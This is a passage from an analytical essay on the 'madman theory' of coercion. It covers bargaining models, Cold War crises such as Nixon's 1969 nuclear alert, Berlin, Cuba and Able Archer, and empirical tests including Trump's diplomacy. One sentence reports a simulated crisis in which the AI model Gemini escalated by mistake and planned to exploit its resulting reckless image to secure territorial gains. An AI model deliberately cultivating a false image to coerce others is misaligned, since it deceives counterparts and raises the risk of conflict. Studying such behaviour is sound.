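If the chance that A is crazy is 1 percent, a sane A cannot always choose peace in equilibrium. If it did, B would take any attack as proof of madness and surrender, so a sane A would gain by attacking. A sane A also cannot always attack, because B would then still think it 99 percent likely to be sane and would retaliate. Instead, a sane A attacks about 10 percent of the time, which makes retaliating and surrendering equally good for B. B retaliates about 91 percent of the time, which makes attacking and choosing peace equally good for a sane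 A. A 1 percent chance of madness therefore leads to a 10 percent chance of war, and both sides are sane in about nine of every ten such wars.

Acharya and Grillo calculate only the case of a 1 percent doubt. The other rows of this table apply the same reasoning to larger doubts. The table counts any retaliation by B as war.

| Chance that A is crazy | A sane A attacks | B retaliates if attacked | Chance of war | A sane A expects | B expects |
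|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 10% | 2 | 2.78 |
| 5% | 53% | 91% | 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a sane A gains nothing from its reputation: it expects 2, the same as from peace, while B is worse off and war is much more likely. A benefits only in the last row, where B is frightened enough to surrender every time. In this model, a moderate reputation for madness is therefore more dangerous than a strong one. A leader who tries to build a strong reputation may first have to pass through the range in which rivals still fight back.

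In this example, a 1 percent chance that A is crazy produces a 10 percent chance of war because B gains only 0.1 from an armistice over surrender. As long as the chance that A is crazy is small enough for B to fight back at all, the chance of war equals that chance divided by B's gain. If an armistice gave B 2 and A 1, a 1 percent chance that A is crazy would produce only a 1 percent chance of war. Small doubts about an attacker's sanity are most dangerous when the victim is so weak that it gains little by resisting even a sane attacker.

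In the full model, either country may be crazy, and B can offer a settlement after an attack. Acharya and Grillo describe two opposing motives. The reputation motive leads a sane country to act crazy in order to get a better settlement, but it has to limit its aggression, or aggression will no longer suggest that it is crazy. The defense motive leads a country to resist so that its opponent will not pretend too often. When both countries are very probably sane, the two motives balance and pretending brings no net gain. Pretending becomes profitable when the prior probability that A is crazy is high enough and B is likely to be sane. If B is likely enough to be crazy, a sane A doesn't attack at all.

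Acharya and Grillo acknowledge that their model leaves out the commitment problem, which is an important omission. Their crazy type accepts a sufficiently generous offer and never returns with a new demand, so surrender looks safer than it may be, even in the last row of the table. McManus (2019) argues in *Crazy Like a Fox?* that perceived madness does harm in real disputes because of the commitment problem.

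### Toughness that evolves and threats by sane states

The models so far take the committed types as given. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, ask where such types might come from. In their version of a standard bargaining model, people's taste for conflict can differ from their material interests, and those who do well materially have more descendants. Some players are "irrationally" tough and will refuse a poor offer even when fighting would leave them worse off. Little and Zeitzoff find that this toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict, and that some fighting is inevitable under the biases that evolve.

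An example much simpler than their model shows why neither kind of player takes over. Two ordinary players split a prize of 100 equally. A tough player gets 55 from an ordinary one, who keeps 45. When two tough players meet, they fight, and each ends up with 30. If tough players are rare, they do better than everyone else and multiply. As they become common, they meet each other more often, and their advantage disappears when they make up a quarter of the population. At that point about 6 percent of meetings end in a fight and everyone averages 48.75, less than the 50 they would get if nobody were tough.

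Parties and voters select a country's leaders, a process that evolution over generations describes poorly. They may reward toughness because it brings better bargains, without seeing that it also makes war more likely. This is an analogy to Little and Zeitzoff's result, which doesn't establish that parties and voters behave this way.

Sane states also face a trade-off between better terms and a higher risk of war. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, treats a threat as a way for a state to raise its bottom line, the least it will accept without fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so each prefers any share above 40 to war. If one state publicly binds itself to fight for anything less than 55, the other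 can still accept 45. If it binds itself to 65, the other is left with 35 and fights. The threatening state rarely knows exactly how much the other will concede, so a larger demand brings a better settlement if it succeeds but is more likely to lead to war.

Kydd and McManus find that assurances matter in fewer situations than threats do. A state needs assurances only if war would break out without them, and they identify two reasons why it might. One is that the sides place little value on a compromise. For example, either claimant may value half of a holy city at much less than half the value of the whole.

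The other reason is a shift in power. Suppose that handing over part of the territory would raise one state's chance of winning a later war from 50 to 80 percent. That state could then insist on at least 70, leaving its rival with 30 or less. The rival can get 40 by fighting now. If it cares mainly about the long run, it will fight unless it believes the other state's promise not to use its new advantage. An agreement to pause an AI project could create the same difficulty, because the side that pauses may be weaker when the next demand comes.

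A reputation for madness makes a state's assurances less believable, which should do the most harm when a concession would shift power. Kydd and McManus also discuss false assurances, including in the Sudetenland crisis. A state that believes a false assurance may have to fight later from a weaker position.

### How far the assumptions hold

Abreu and Gul assume that both players know the probability that each of them is irrational, and that each knows the other knows it. Governments have no such shared figure. Suppose that in the earlier example each player believes his own prior is 10 percent and the other's is 1 percent. Each then expects the other to concede at once with probability 0.9 and expects a 0.58 share of the prize, so their expected shares add up to more than the whole. Neither concedes, each takes the other's refusal as evidence of commitment, and they enter the slow contest,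 in which they lose a fifth of the prize. Small errors also matter. If player 2's prior is 2 percent instead of 1, his chance of conceding at once falls from 90 to 80 percent, and no intelligence service can estimate the probability that a leader is irrational that precisely.

Most of these models also cover only one dispute, whereas the United States and China bargain over chips and rare earths at the same time. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player who negotiates with two opponents at once and is either rational in both negotiations or irrational in both. If she concedes to one opponent, the other sees it and learns that she is rational. They prove that this shared reputation never makes her better off than two separate negotiations would, and sometimes makes her worse off.

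Linking the negotiations hurts the central player most when her reputation lies between those of her two opponents. Suppose that the chance of being committed is 5 percent for her, 10 percent for the strong opponent and 1 percent for the weak one. Each player demands 0.6, and the two disputes have equal stakes. In separate negotiations, she would expect 0.4 from the strong opponent and 0.56 from the weak one, who would concede at once with probability 0.8. When the negotiations are linked, her total falls below 0.96. Conceding to either opponent now means giving up both disputes, so she is more reluctant to concede. To keep her bargaining, the weak opponent has to concede faster early on, but he is less likely to concede at the very start, and she may have to concede to him instead. The weak opponent gains from the link and the strong one loses. The central player's loss persists even when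 every player's chance of being committed becomes tiny.

McManus also rates madness confined to one issue above madness that shows everywhere, because rivals fear what a leader who seems mad about everything will do after they comply. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, a concession settles each dispute for good, so this fear does not arise. Their central player suffers because she cannot be flexible in one dispute without looking flexible in the other.

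The models also assume that an opponent learns only from offers, concessions and attacks, and not from spies, leaked memos or former advisers. Suppose player 2 thinks there is a 10 percent chance that player 1 is committed, then gets a report that is four times as likely to appear if player 1 is rational. Player 2's estimate drops to 2.7 percent. If player 1 sees a 1 percent chance that player 2 is committed, the probability that player 2 concedes immediately falls from 90 to 63 percent. McManus cites work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

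A reputation for madness can also arise by accident, and a calculating player may then use it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which Google's AI model Gemini escalated by mistake, inferred that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to exploit this "madman" image to secure its territorial gains.

Finally, the committed type is mad only in that he sticks to a fixed demand, and in Abreu and Gul's model he is satisfied once he gets it. McManus objects that such definitions don't cover everything people mean by madness. An impulsive leader might drop his demand on a whim, and that possibility would weaken him. In the worked example, an opponent is willing to wait if he thinks the other side will give in at a rate of 0.2 a year. If an impulsive leader drops his demands at a rate of 0.3 a year, his opponent does better by waiting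 than by conceding. If the leader might also attack on impulse, the opponent would have to weigh the chance of a sudden concession against the chance of a sudden war.

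## How rivals read unpredictable leaders in Cold War crises

In the bargaining models, a rival sees every refusal and attack and revises its opinion accordingly. Cold War governments had to judge each other from ship movements, intercepted radio traffic and outbursts at summits. They overlooked some signals that the other side had planned for months, and they read intentions into accidents.

### The nuclear alert of October 1969

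Nixon's faith in nuclear threats came from the Korean War. He was vice president when the fighting stopped in 1953, and President Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China, passed through the Indian prime minister, had helped end it. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute in Washington, State Department officials searched for a record of this warning in 1965 but could "find no documentary support in such specific terms". The secretary of state's own notes mention only a remark that America would probably fight harder if the talks failed. The Archive's historians think Mao had more important reasons for ending the war, so Nixon may have modeled his strategy on a threat that had little effect.

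In 1969 Richard Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to push North Vietnam into concessions at the Paris peace talks. A White House memo that March proposed making Moscow worry that the Americans were losing patience and "may get out of control". The first attempts achieved little. The navy practiced laying mines in the Philippines so that Hanoi would fear a blockade of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. Hanoi did not respond, but two US Senate investigators noticed the extra mines and grew worried. In July Nixon warned Hanoi through a French intermediary that without a solution by November 1 he would resort to "any means necessary". *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes a staged phone call in late September, which Nixon made while his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon's message for Dobrynin was that the train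 had left the station.

A real plan to mine and bomb North Vietnam backed the deadline, and one draft included two options for using nuclear weapons. Nixon dropped the plan in October. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had argued that it would not be decisive, and Nixon feared how antiwar demonstrators would react. He ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

Kissinger had already weakened the threat. In May he had told Dobrynin that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam after a "fairly reasonable interval." This suggested that Nixon could accept losing in a few years, which was hard to reconcile with a willingness to do anything to win. Moscow therefore had little reason to believe that Nixon's preferences were extreme, and he could only hope to seem erratic.

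The alert ran from October 13 to 30. *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to the bomber force, called for actions "discernible to the Soviets" that "should not be threatening". The second condition was at odds with the aim of appearing mad. Commanders grounded training flights, put more bombers on ground alert and sent missile submarines to sea. A destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for Haiphong. The formal alert level, DEFCON, did not change.

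The best-known part began on October 27. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *The Madman Myth*, write that 18 B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew straight toward the Soviet Union and then circled for days near its border. But the order that Burr and Kimball published placed the bombers in an orbit over eastern Alaska, near Eielson air base, which is more than 500 miles from Soviet territory. Soviet radar operators could easily have taken planes circling there for an exercise.

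The flights were dangerous in any case. The air force had stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons on board after a B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968 and scattered plutonium on the ice. The alert also coincided with High Heels, an annual exercise in which headquarters around the world rehearsed nuclear war. Intelligence officials feared that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons while watching real bombers go on alert. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area. Planners also rejected extra reconnaissance flights around the Soviet Union because of the risk of an incident. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) conclude that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds", because it was ineffective as well as dangerous.

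According to the abstract of *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, officials also fought some of Nixon's orders and ignored others, while commanders carried out further ones with extra vigor when it suited their organizations. What the Soviets could observe therefore depended partly on officers who did not know what message they were supposed to send. One of them, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained to Laird afterwards that he could hardly measure the operation's success when "the objectives of the test are unknown", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*.

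The Soviets noticed some of the alert. Their navy spotted American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden, and on October 21 Soviet ships in the Red Sea reversed course. But on October 27 the CIA reported no sign of "acute concern" in Moscow. The National Security Archive has found no mention of the alert in the memoirs of Dobrynin or the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Much of the American intelligence on Soviet reactions is still secret, so the lack of recorded concern is weak evidence that nobody in Moscow was worried. Sechser and Fuhrmann think the Soviets were at best confused and at worst saw a bluff.

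Nixon's personal performance may have worked better than his bombers. He told Kissinger to shake his head and tell Dobrynin that the president was "out of control". Dobrynin reported to Moscow on Nixon's "growing emotionalism and lack of balance" over Vietnam. But neither Soviet policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in Paris changed. Even if Moscow was frightened, it may have been unable to deliver what Nixon wanted, because Hanoi had its own aims. Nixon then let his November 1 deadline pass without taking the promised "measures of great consequence and force", which gave Moscow and Hanoi a reason to discount the next deadline.

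State Department historians could not determine the purpose of the alert, even with access to the classified record. One explanation is Vietnam. The other is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. At the time, American intelligence reported that Soviet leaders were considering such a strike, and China had put its own forces on alert. Kissinger gives this second explanation some support in his memoirs, where he writes vaguely that Washington "raised our profile somewhat" to show it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China.

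The evidence for Vietnam is stronger. The planning documents mention November 1, Nixon's deadline for Hanoi. On October 17 Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Nixon might have had both purposes, but the Soviets would have needed to know which one he had in mind to know how to end the alert. They couldn't tell from a bomber over Alaska whether he wanted them to press Hanoi or to leave China alone.

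### Khrushchev and Berlin, 1958 to 1961

In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to turn West Berlin into a demilitarized "free city". If they refused, he said, he would hand control of the access routes to East Germany, and an attack on East Germany would mean war with the Soviet bloc. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, although the Soviet Union had very few that could reach the United States.

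Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister and the Western leader most willing to bargain, went to Moscow in February 1959 to seek a compromise, and Khrushchev humiliated him. Time's *Cold War* reported that British officials became less ready to lecture their allies about inflexibility and no longer thought another Berlin airlift too provocative. Macmillan kept trying to reach an interim agreement, and *Britain and the Soviet Union*, a doctoral thesis, follows his efforts until May 1960. Khrushchev's pressure also won him a foreign ministers' conference and an invitation to the United States, but it did not win him Berlin.

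Western observers disagreed about Khrushchev's sanity. After he turned on Eisenhower in 1960, the *New York Daily News* asked whether he was "going nuts". Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* wrote that, if so, the West must be ready to protect itself from a "deranged operator of a destructive military machine". Time's *The Cold War*, which quotes them both, judged that Khrushchev was no madman and had risen through relentless political cunning. Krock saw possible madness as a reason for the West to arm itself rather than give way, which is the response McManus's typology would lead one to expect when a leader seems generally deranged.

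Diplomats saw similar changes of mood in Khrushchev's subordinates. In ADST's *The Berlin Crisis of 1961* (2015), an American diplomat recalls a very pleasant first meeting with Gromyko. About a week later, Gromyko was cold and hostile and delivered a 45-minute tirade. Because the change was so complete, it seems more likely that Gromyko was following instructions from above than that he had lost control.

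Khrushchev also faced pressure that had little to do with his temperament. According to the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*, American spy flights over the Soviet Union gave his critics an argument against coexistence with the West. Mao accused him of betraying communism, and Soviet officers complained about his troop cuts. Western officials who watched only his moods would have missed much of this. They could also have missed the role of his ally Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, whose economic policies were driving refugees into West Berlin. A CIA history, citing Hope Harrison, describes the Berlin Wall as almost wholly an East German project.

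At Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev renewed his demand, now with a year-end deadline, and told Kennedy that there would be war if the West resisted. American officials later recalled that it had been hard to know whether to take such threats seriously. Kennedy prepared for the worst, and in July he asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defense and for authority to call up reservists. When East Germany closed the border in August, Western governments accepted it, since the wall did not affect their rights in West Berlin.

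Khrushchev's larger demand failed partly because abandoning West Berlin would have damaged every American promise to defend an ally, and a small added risk of war did not outweigh that. He had also already let one deadline lapse, which made his threat less credible. If Western governments had initially seen a 30 percent chance that he meant it, and assumed that a leader who meant it would let a deadline pass one time in five while a bluffer always would, their estimate would have fallen to 8 percent after one missed deadline and 2 percent after two. Khrushchev was also bluffing about his missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence, using satellite photographs, credited the Soviet Union with only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on October 17. Four days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said publicly how far ahead the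 United States was.

Later that month General Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in Berlin, sent armed escorts through the checkpoint to assert American rights. He was convinced that the Soviets would back down if the Americans showed resolve. The Atlantic Council recounts that East German guards gave way for several days, and then Khrushchev ordered his forces to match the Americans tank for tank. Both sides withdrew after private contacts. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* notes that archives opened since the Cold War show that the Berlin crisis was more dangerous than people had believed. Khrushchev's threats were weak as coercion, but they brought tanks so close together that a local commander's mistake could have had serious consequences.

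### Cuba, October 1962: what neither leader ordered

The most frightening events of the Cuban missile crisis came from people and machines that Kennedy and Khrushchev did not control. On October 27, 1962, an American U-2 pilot got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons went to escort him home. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 against Moscow's instructions. Sechser and Fuhrmann add that American radar stations falsely reported Soviet missile launches several times. American destroyer crews also dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

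Each government had to decide what the other side's accident meant. Kennedy and his advisers at first thought Moscow had ordered the shooting down of the U-2 to escalate the crisis. They had agreed days earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy held back. Following the plan would have killed Soviet soldiers in response to a decision Khrushchev had not made. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the stray U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

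This was the shared risk that Schelling described, not the kind of unpredictability that Nixon tried to project. Neither leader could have removed that risk by convincing the other that he was sane. Khrushchev understood this and urged Kennedy not to pull on the rope tied in "the knot of war", because the knot might become too tight for anyone to undo.

That fear may have helped end the crisis. But Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 19 crises in which one side made nuclear threats, and in almost none did leaders express much worry about losing control. They attribute this to the "illusion of control", people's tendency to believe they control events that have outside causes. The risk of losing control can therefore exist without frightening anyone into concessions. Even in the Cuban crisis, the cause of the Soviet retreat is disputed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, credited America's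 overwhelming conventional forces in the region, not its nuclear weapons.

The leaders also made mistakes. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, notes that Kennedy forgot during the crisis that the United States had placed comparable missiles in Turkey. In the month before the crisis, he and Khrushchev had both publicly drawn red lines that later limited their options. Afterwards they set up a hotline, which could help a leader explain an accident, but only after he had learned of it himself.

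### Able Archer, November 1983

In the fourth case, the Americans did not intend a threat. Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from November 7 to 11, when relations were already tense. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and had just ordered the invasion of Grenada. In September a Soviet pilot had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

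The alarming account began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He said Moscow feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed American intelligence records and largely supported the alarm. According to the National Security Archive, the board found that Washington "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It also called the Warsaw Pact's military response "unparalleled in scale" and believed that some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or counter a NATO strike.

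Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used East German, Czechoslovak and other Warsaw Pact archives and found that officials knew NATO's Able Archer 83 was an exercise. East German military intelligence described the scenario accurately in advance and attributed its nuclear phase to the aims of the exercise. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored the circuits that would have carried a real launch order and believed they would recognize one. The Politburo would have had to approve a preemptive strike, but its next meeting, on November 15, dealt only with domestic business.

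Gordievsky connected the fear to Project RYaN, a KGB effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack from hundreds of indicators. Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that its builders did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The timing of the military alert also counts against the alarming version. Some Soviet units raised their readiness, but the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on November 9, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. A government that expected an attack under cover of the exercise would have been unlikely to end its alert then.

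The dispute continues because each side has evidence the other lacks. Miles has few KGB records and relies in part on what Soviet officials said years later, when they had reason to look calm. The board worked from American and British sources, which are better evidence of what Soviet forces did than of why they did it. A writer for Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, objects that many of the Soviet military measures are still blacked out in the released report. Miles has the better case on the narrower question of whether Soviet leaders considered striking first, though some commanders may have been more nervous than the Politburo.

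In July 1981, the future Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, since they were not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them. He disliked what he called Reagan's "vulgar speeches", but he judged him by what the United States stood to lose. He worried more about an accident than about Reagan's character, and in June 1983, as Soviet leader, he told a visiting American, Averell Harriman, that war might come through miscalculation.

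The belief that Moscow was afraid affected the West whether or not it was correct. Reagan wrote in his diary on November 18 that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. He did not mention Able Archer. The British government looked for a way to raise possible Soviet misunderstandings with Washington. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the board itself later warned against assuming that Soviet leaders must know America's intentions to be peaceful. All of them were thinking about assurance, which had received little attention in Nixon's alert.

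### Schlesinger and the brake on a president

In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to check any unusual order from the White House with him before acting on it. Newspapers reported the story later that month, after Nixon had resigned. The evidence for it is largely what Schlesinger and other officials told reporters. The legal basis for such an instruction was doubtful, because a president needs nobody's consent to order the use of nuclear weapons.

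A rival that learns of a brake like this will believe the leader's threats less. In the earlier example, the target gave in to the leader who was dangerous only when provoked because complying cut the risk of attack from 10 percent to 1 percent. If subordinates block half of all his orders to attack, those risks fall to 5 percent and 0.5 percent. Complying then reduces the target's expected loss by only 4.5, less than the 5 it would give up, so it refuses.

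A more selective brake could have the opposite effect. The leader who was dangerous at all times attacked 20 percent of the time after defiance and 17 percent after compliance. If his officers stopped only unprovoked attacks and cut the rate after compliance to 5 percent, complying would spare the target an expected loss of 15, and it would give in. Sensible subordinates can therefore provide the assurance that an erratic leader cannot. But they would have to distinguish orders for unprovoked attacks from orders that answer defiance, and their rivals would have to trust them to do so. Schlesinger's reported test was whether an order was "unusual", and a deliberate nuclear first strike in answer to defiance would surely count as unusual too. His brake was also secret while Nixon held office, so it could not have reassured Moscow, even though it could have prevented a disaster.

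Subordinates sometimes escalate a crisis rather than slow it down. Clay pressed harder in Berlin than Washington's caution suggested, and some commanders in 1969 did more than Nixon's orders required. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger pursued the madman strategy in Nixon's absence during the Middle East war of October 1973. A rival who understands how a president thinks may still misjudge the people who act for him.

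### Few cases, and no nuclear war

Schelling's warning about surviving Russian roulette still applies here, because four peaceful endings are only slightly better evidence of safety than one. If each of these crises had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of all four ending peacefully would have been 81 percent. If each had carried a 0.1 percent chance, it would have been 99.6 percent. The peaceful record therefore favors the lower estimate over the higher one by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.

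The four cases are also not interchangeable. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk of nuclear war in 66 years of deterrence, though it made up only 0.13 percent of the time. By that estimate, the month was about 80 times as dangerous as an average one, so a conclusion about the whole period could depend heavily on how one interprets a few days in October 1962. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different crises follow different logics, which would explain why scholars who choose different cases reach different conclusions about the effects of nuclear weapons.

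The archives are best on what leaders ordered and what their opponents did next. They show that Nixon ordered an alert to influence Moscow and that Soviet policy on Vietnam stayed the same. The madman theory is about what opponents believed, and the evidence on that is much weaker because so many Soviet records are closed. The choice of cases may also make threats look less useful than they are, because a rival who gave way at the first hint of madness would have left no crisis for historians to study.

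## Tests of the madman theory in dispute data, experiments and recent US policy

Only a handful of Cold War leaders tried to look mad, too few to show whether the tactic usually works. Political scientists have since looked for its effects in data on international disputes and in survey experiments, where researchers control what participants are told about a leader. They have also observed Donald Trump, who praised unpredictability as a candidate in 2016 and has practiced it as president. Most of this work suggests that perceived madness makes a threat somewhat more believable but seldom gets a leader what he wants.

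### Leaders the press called crazy

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus ran the first large statistical test of the madman theory. She rated each leader's reputation for madness by how news reports described him, then examined whether that reputation helped him deter other states and bargain in crises.

McManus first tested whether a reputation for madness helps general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges from other states without threatening any of them in particular. She found that perceived madness harms it, so a leader who tries to keep rivals quiet by looking dangerous is more likely to provoke them. She attributes the harm to the commitment problem, since leaving such a leader alone does little to make his neighbors safer.

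In disputes that had already begun, a reputation for madness sometimes hurt and sometimes helped. LSE (2017) reported results from an earlier version of the study, comparing "sane", "slightly mad" and "really mad" leaders. Really mad leaders seemed to get away with some provocations because their targets were less likely to respond in kind, which supports the theory. But these leaders were also less likely than the others to win, which meant changing the status quo in their favor or making the other side clearly yield. Such a reputation might therefore be more useful to a leader who wants to shell a border post without reprisal than to one who wants a rival to dismantle a weapons program.

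Nuclear weapons do not seem to help with demands like that either. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared more than 200 attempts at military coercion between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded slightly less often than other states. If the fear of stumbling into nuclear war made targets give in, nuclear-armed states should have done better. But they may have made harder demands, which would lower their success rate even if the weapons helped. The comparison is also a better test of Schelling's shared risk than of madness, since most leaders of nuclear states have not tried to seem mad.

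### Who gets called crazy

Journalists are more likely to call a leader "crazy" if he is already quarreling with the West, and such a leader is also more likely to end up in disputes for reasons unrelated to his sanity.

A reputation for madness can appear to invite challenges when bad relations with the West make both more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 leaders are on bad terms with the West and face a challenge in half of all years, while the other 80 face one in a tenth of them. The press calls half of the first group crazy and 5 percent of the second. The leaders it calls crazy face challenges in 39 percent of years, and everyone else in 15 percent. The label has no effect on anyone's behavior in this example, yet it appears to more than double the risk of a challenge. Researchers can reduce this distortion by comparing leaders with similar alliances and UN voting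 records, but they cannot be sure of removing it.

Conflict can also create a reputation for madness. Good Authority describes how Vladimir Putin helped strengthen his image as a madman by using force when many Western analysts predicted that it could go badly for him. Such a leader would appear in the data as both mad and at war, even though the war produced much of his reputation. Counting only press reports from before each dispute would help, unless those reports were already about the tension that led to it.

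Press labels also cannot show what presidents and prime ministers privately believed. Campbell-Seremetis (2020) makes this objection to McManus's measure in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, though he is even more skeptical of the madman theory than she is. He argues that leaders who seem mad are more likely to face threats and force and to do badly in negotiations. One chapter examines American diplomacy in the Korean War, when Washington saw China as an irrational adversary and the Soviet Union as a reasonable one, and treated them differently.

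McManus's statistical averages also probably mix leaders whose reputation for madness helped them with leaders it hurt. She expects madness about a single issue to help a leader and madness about everything to hurt him, but newspapers that call someone crazy seldom specify which kind they mean. An essay from Tufts University calls recent research on the theory "less definitive" than the older, uniformly skeptical literature, and cites McManus's narrow conditions for success as the reason.

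### Experiments on madness and anger

Survey experiments randomly assign respondents to read about either a leader who seems mad or an ordinary one, so the results do not depend on which real leaders are labeled mad. Schwartz (2023) ran five such experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in coercing foreign adversaries, but also significant disadvantages at home that may cancel them out.

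Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* cites surveys of the American public as evidence that voters value competence and tend to disapprove of a leader who seems unstable. It explains that foreign governments notice this disapproval and doubt that he can keep up a costly policy for long. Nixon understood this problem and hid his attempts to look mad from the American public. In 1973 he said privately that the country would never have a madman as president because the system threw such people out.

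Whether a threat works can depend on how long the target expects the punishment to last, even if the president's willingness to impose it stays the same. Suppose a tariff would cost a country 10 a year and the concession demanded would cost it 20 once. If the country expects the tariff to last four years, refusing would cost it 40, so it gives in. If it expects angry voters to force the president to drop the tariff after three months, refusing would cost only 2.5, so it waits.

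Schwartz considers his findings clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research provided. His verdict is more favorable than McManus's partly because his experiments can isolate how a leader's apparent madness affects a threat. McManus's data record how disputes turned out, which also depends on domestic opposition, the target's fear of further demands and any bad decisions by the leader. A leader who is really mad may pick fights he cannot win, and in her data those losses would make a reputation for madness look less effective.

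The two scholars also agree on the central point. McManus concludes from a survey and survey experiments of her own that perceived madness makes threats more credible. But it also makes promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

They differ more on why the benefit disappears. If voters were the main obstacle, dictators should benefit from seeming mad, because they have less to fear from public disapproval. Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Qaddafi did not, which fits McManus's explanation better. Both men are poor test cases, though, because they faced a vastly stronger United States.

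Survey respondents are also a weak substitute for a government in a crisis. They risk nothing by standing firm, and they learn about the leader from a few paragraphs rather than from years of watching him.

The same caution applies to laboratory negotiations. McManus cites a 2013 study by Sinaceur and colleagues, which found that negotiators can extract concessions by being emotionally inconsistent. Such an experiment ends when the bargaining does, so nobody can use a concession to attack the other side a year later. It can therefore show the benefit of unpredictability without the commitment problem that offsets it.

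### North Korea and Iran in Trump's first term

In 2017 Trump's trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, proposed giving South Korea 30 days to make trade concessions. According to Responsible Statecraft, Trump told him to tell the Koreans instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". A letter withdrawing the US from the two countries' trade agreement later lay on Trump's desk for him to sign, but his chief economic adviser, Gary Cohn, reportedly took it away.

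Seitz and Talmadge (2020) judge in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* that the madman approach failed against North Korea and Iran. They write that targets often miss or misread a madman's signal, and that those who understand it may not believe it. Even targets who believe it may doubt that giving in would make them safe.

Allies can restrain a leader who wants to look reckless. In 1950 Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons in Korea. Four days later the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arrived in Washington, and Truman eventually promised to consult the British before any nuclear strike. A leader who tells his allies nothing avoids such promises, but the allies may work against him when they find out.

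North Korea is the most useful case for Trump's defenders. In 2017 Trump threatened the country with "fire and fury" and told the United Nations that he might "totally destroy" it. The next year he met Kim Jong Un in Singapore and spoke of their "special bond". North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon or an intercontinental missile from 2018 until the end of Trump's first term.

Seitz and Talmadge doubt that the threats caused this pause. Kim may not have needed more tests then. At the end of 2019 he announced that he no longer felt bound by the moratorium because the United States had not kept its own commitments. This suggests that he had paused partly to get a meeting and see what Trump would offer. North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022, after Trump had left office, which is consistent with a temporary pause but also with the view that only Trump had frightened Kim.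 Trump did not get the denuclearization he had demanded, and the North Korean arsenal grew.

Trump's officials made his threats against North Korea less believable. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in Seoul that the American goal was "not war", and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said there was no imminent threat of one. Kim also had reason to doubt Trump's promises. If Kim gave up his weapons and Trump then changed his mind, Kim would face the next demand without them.

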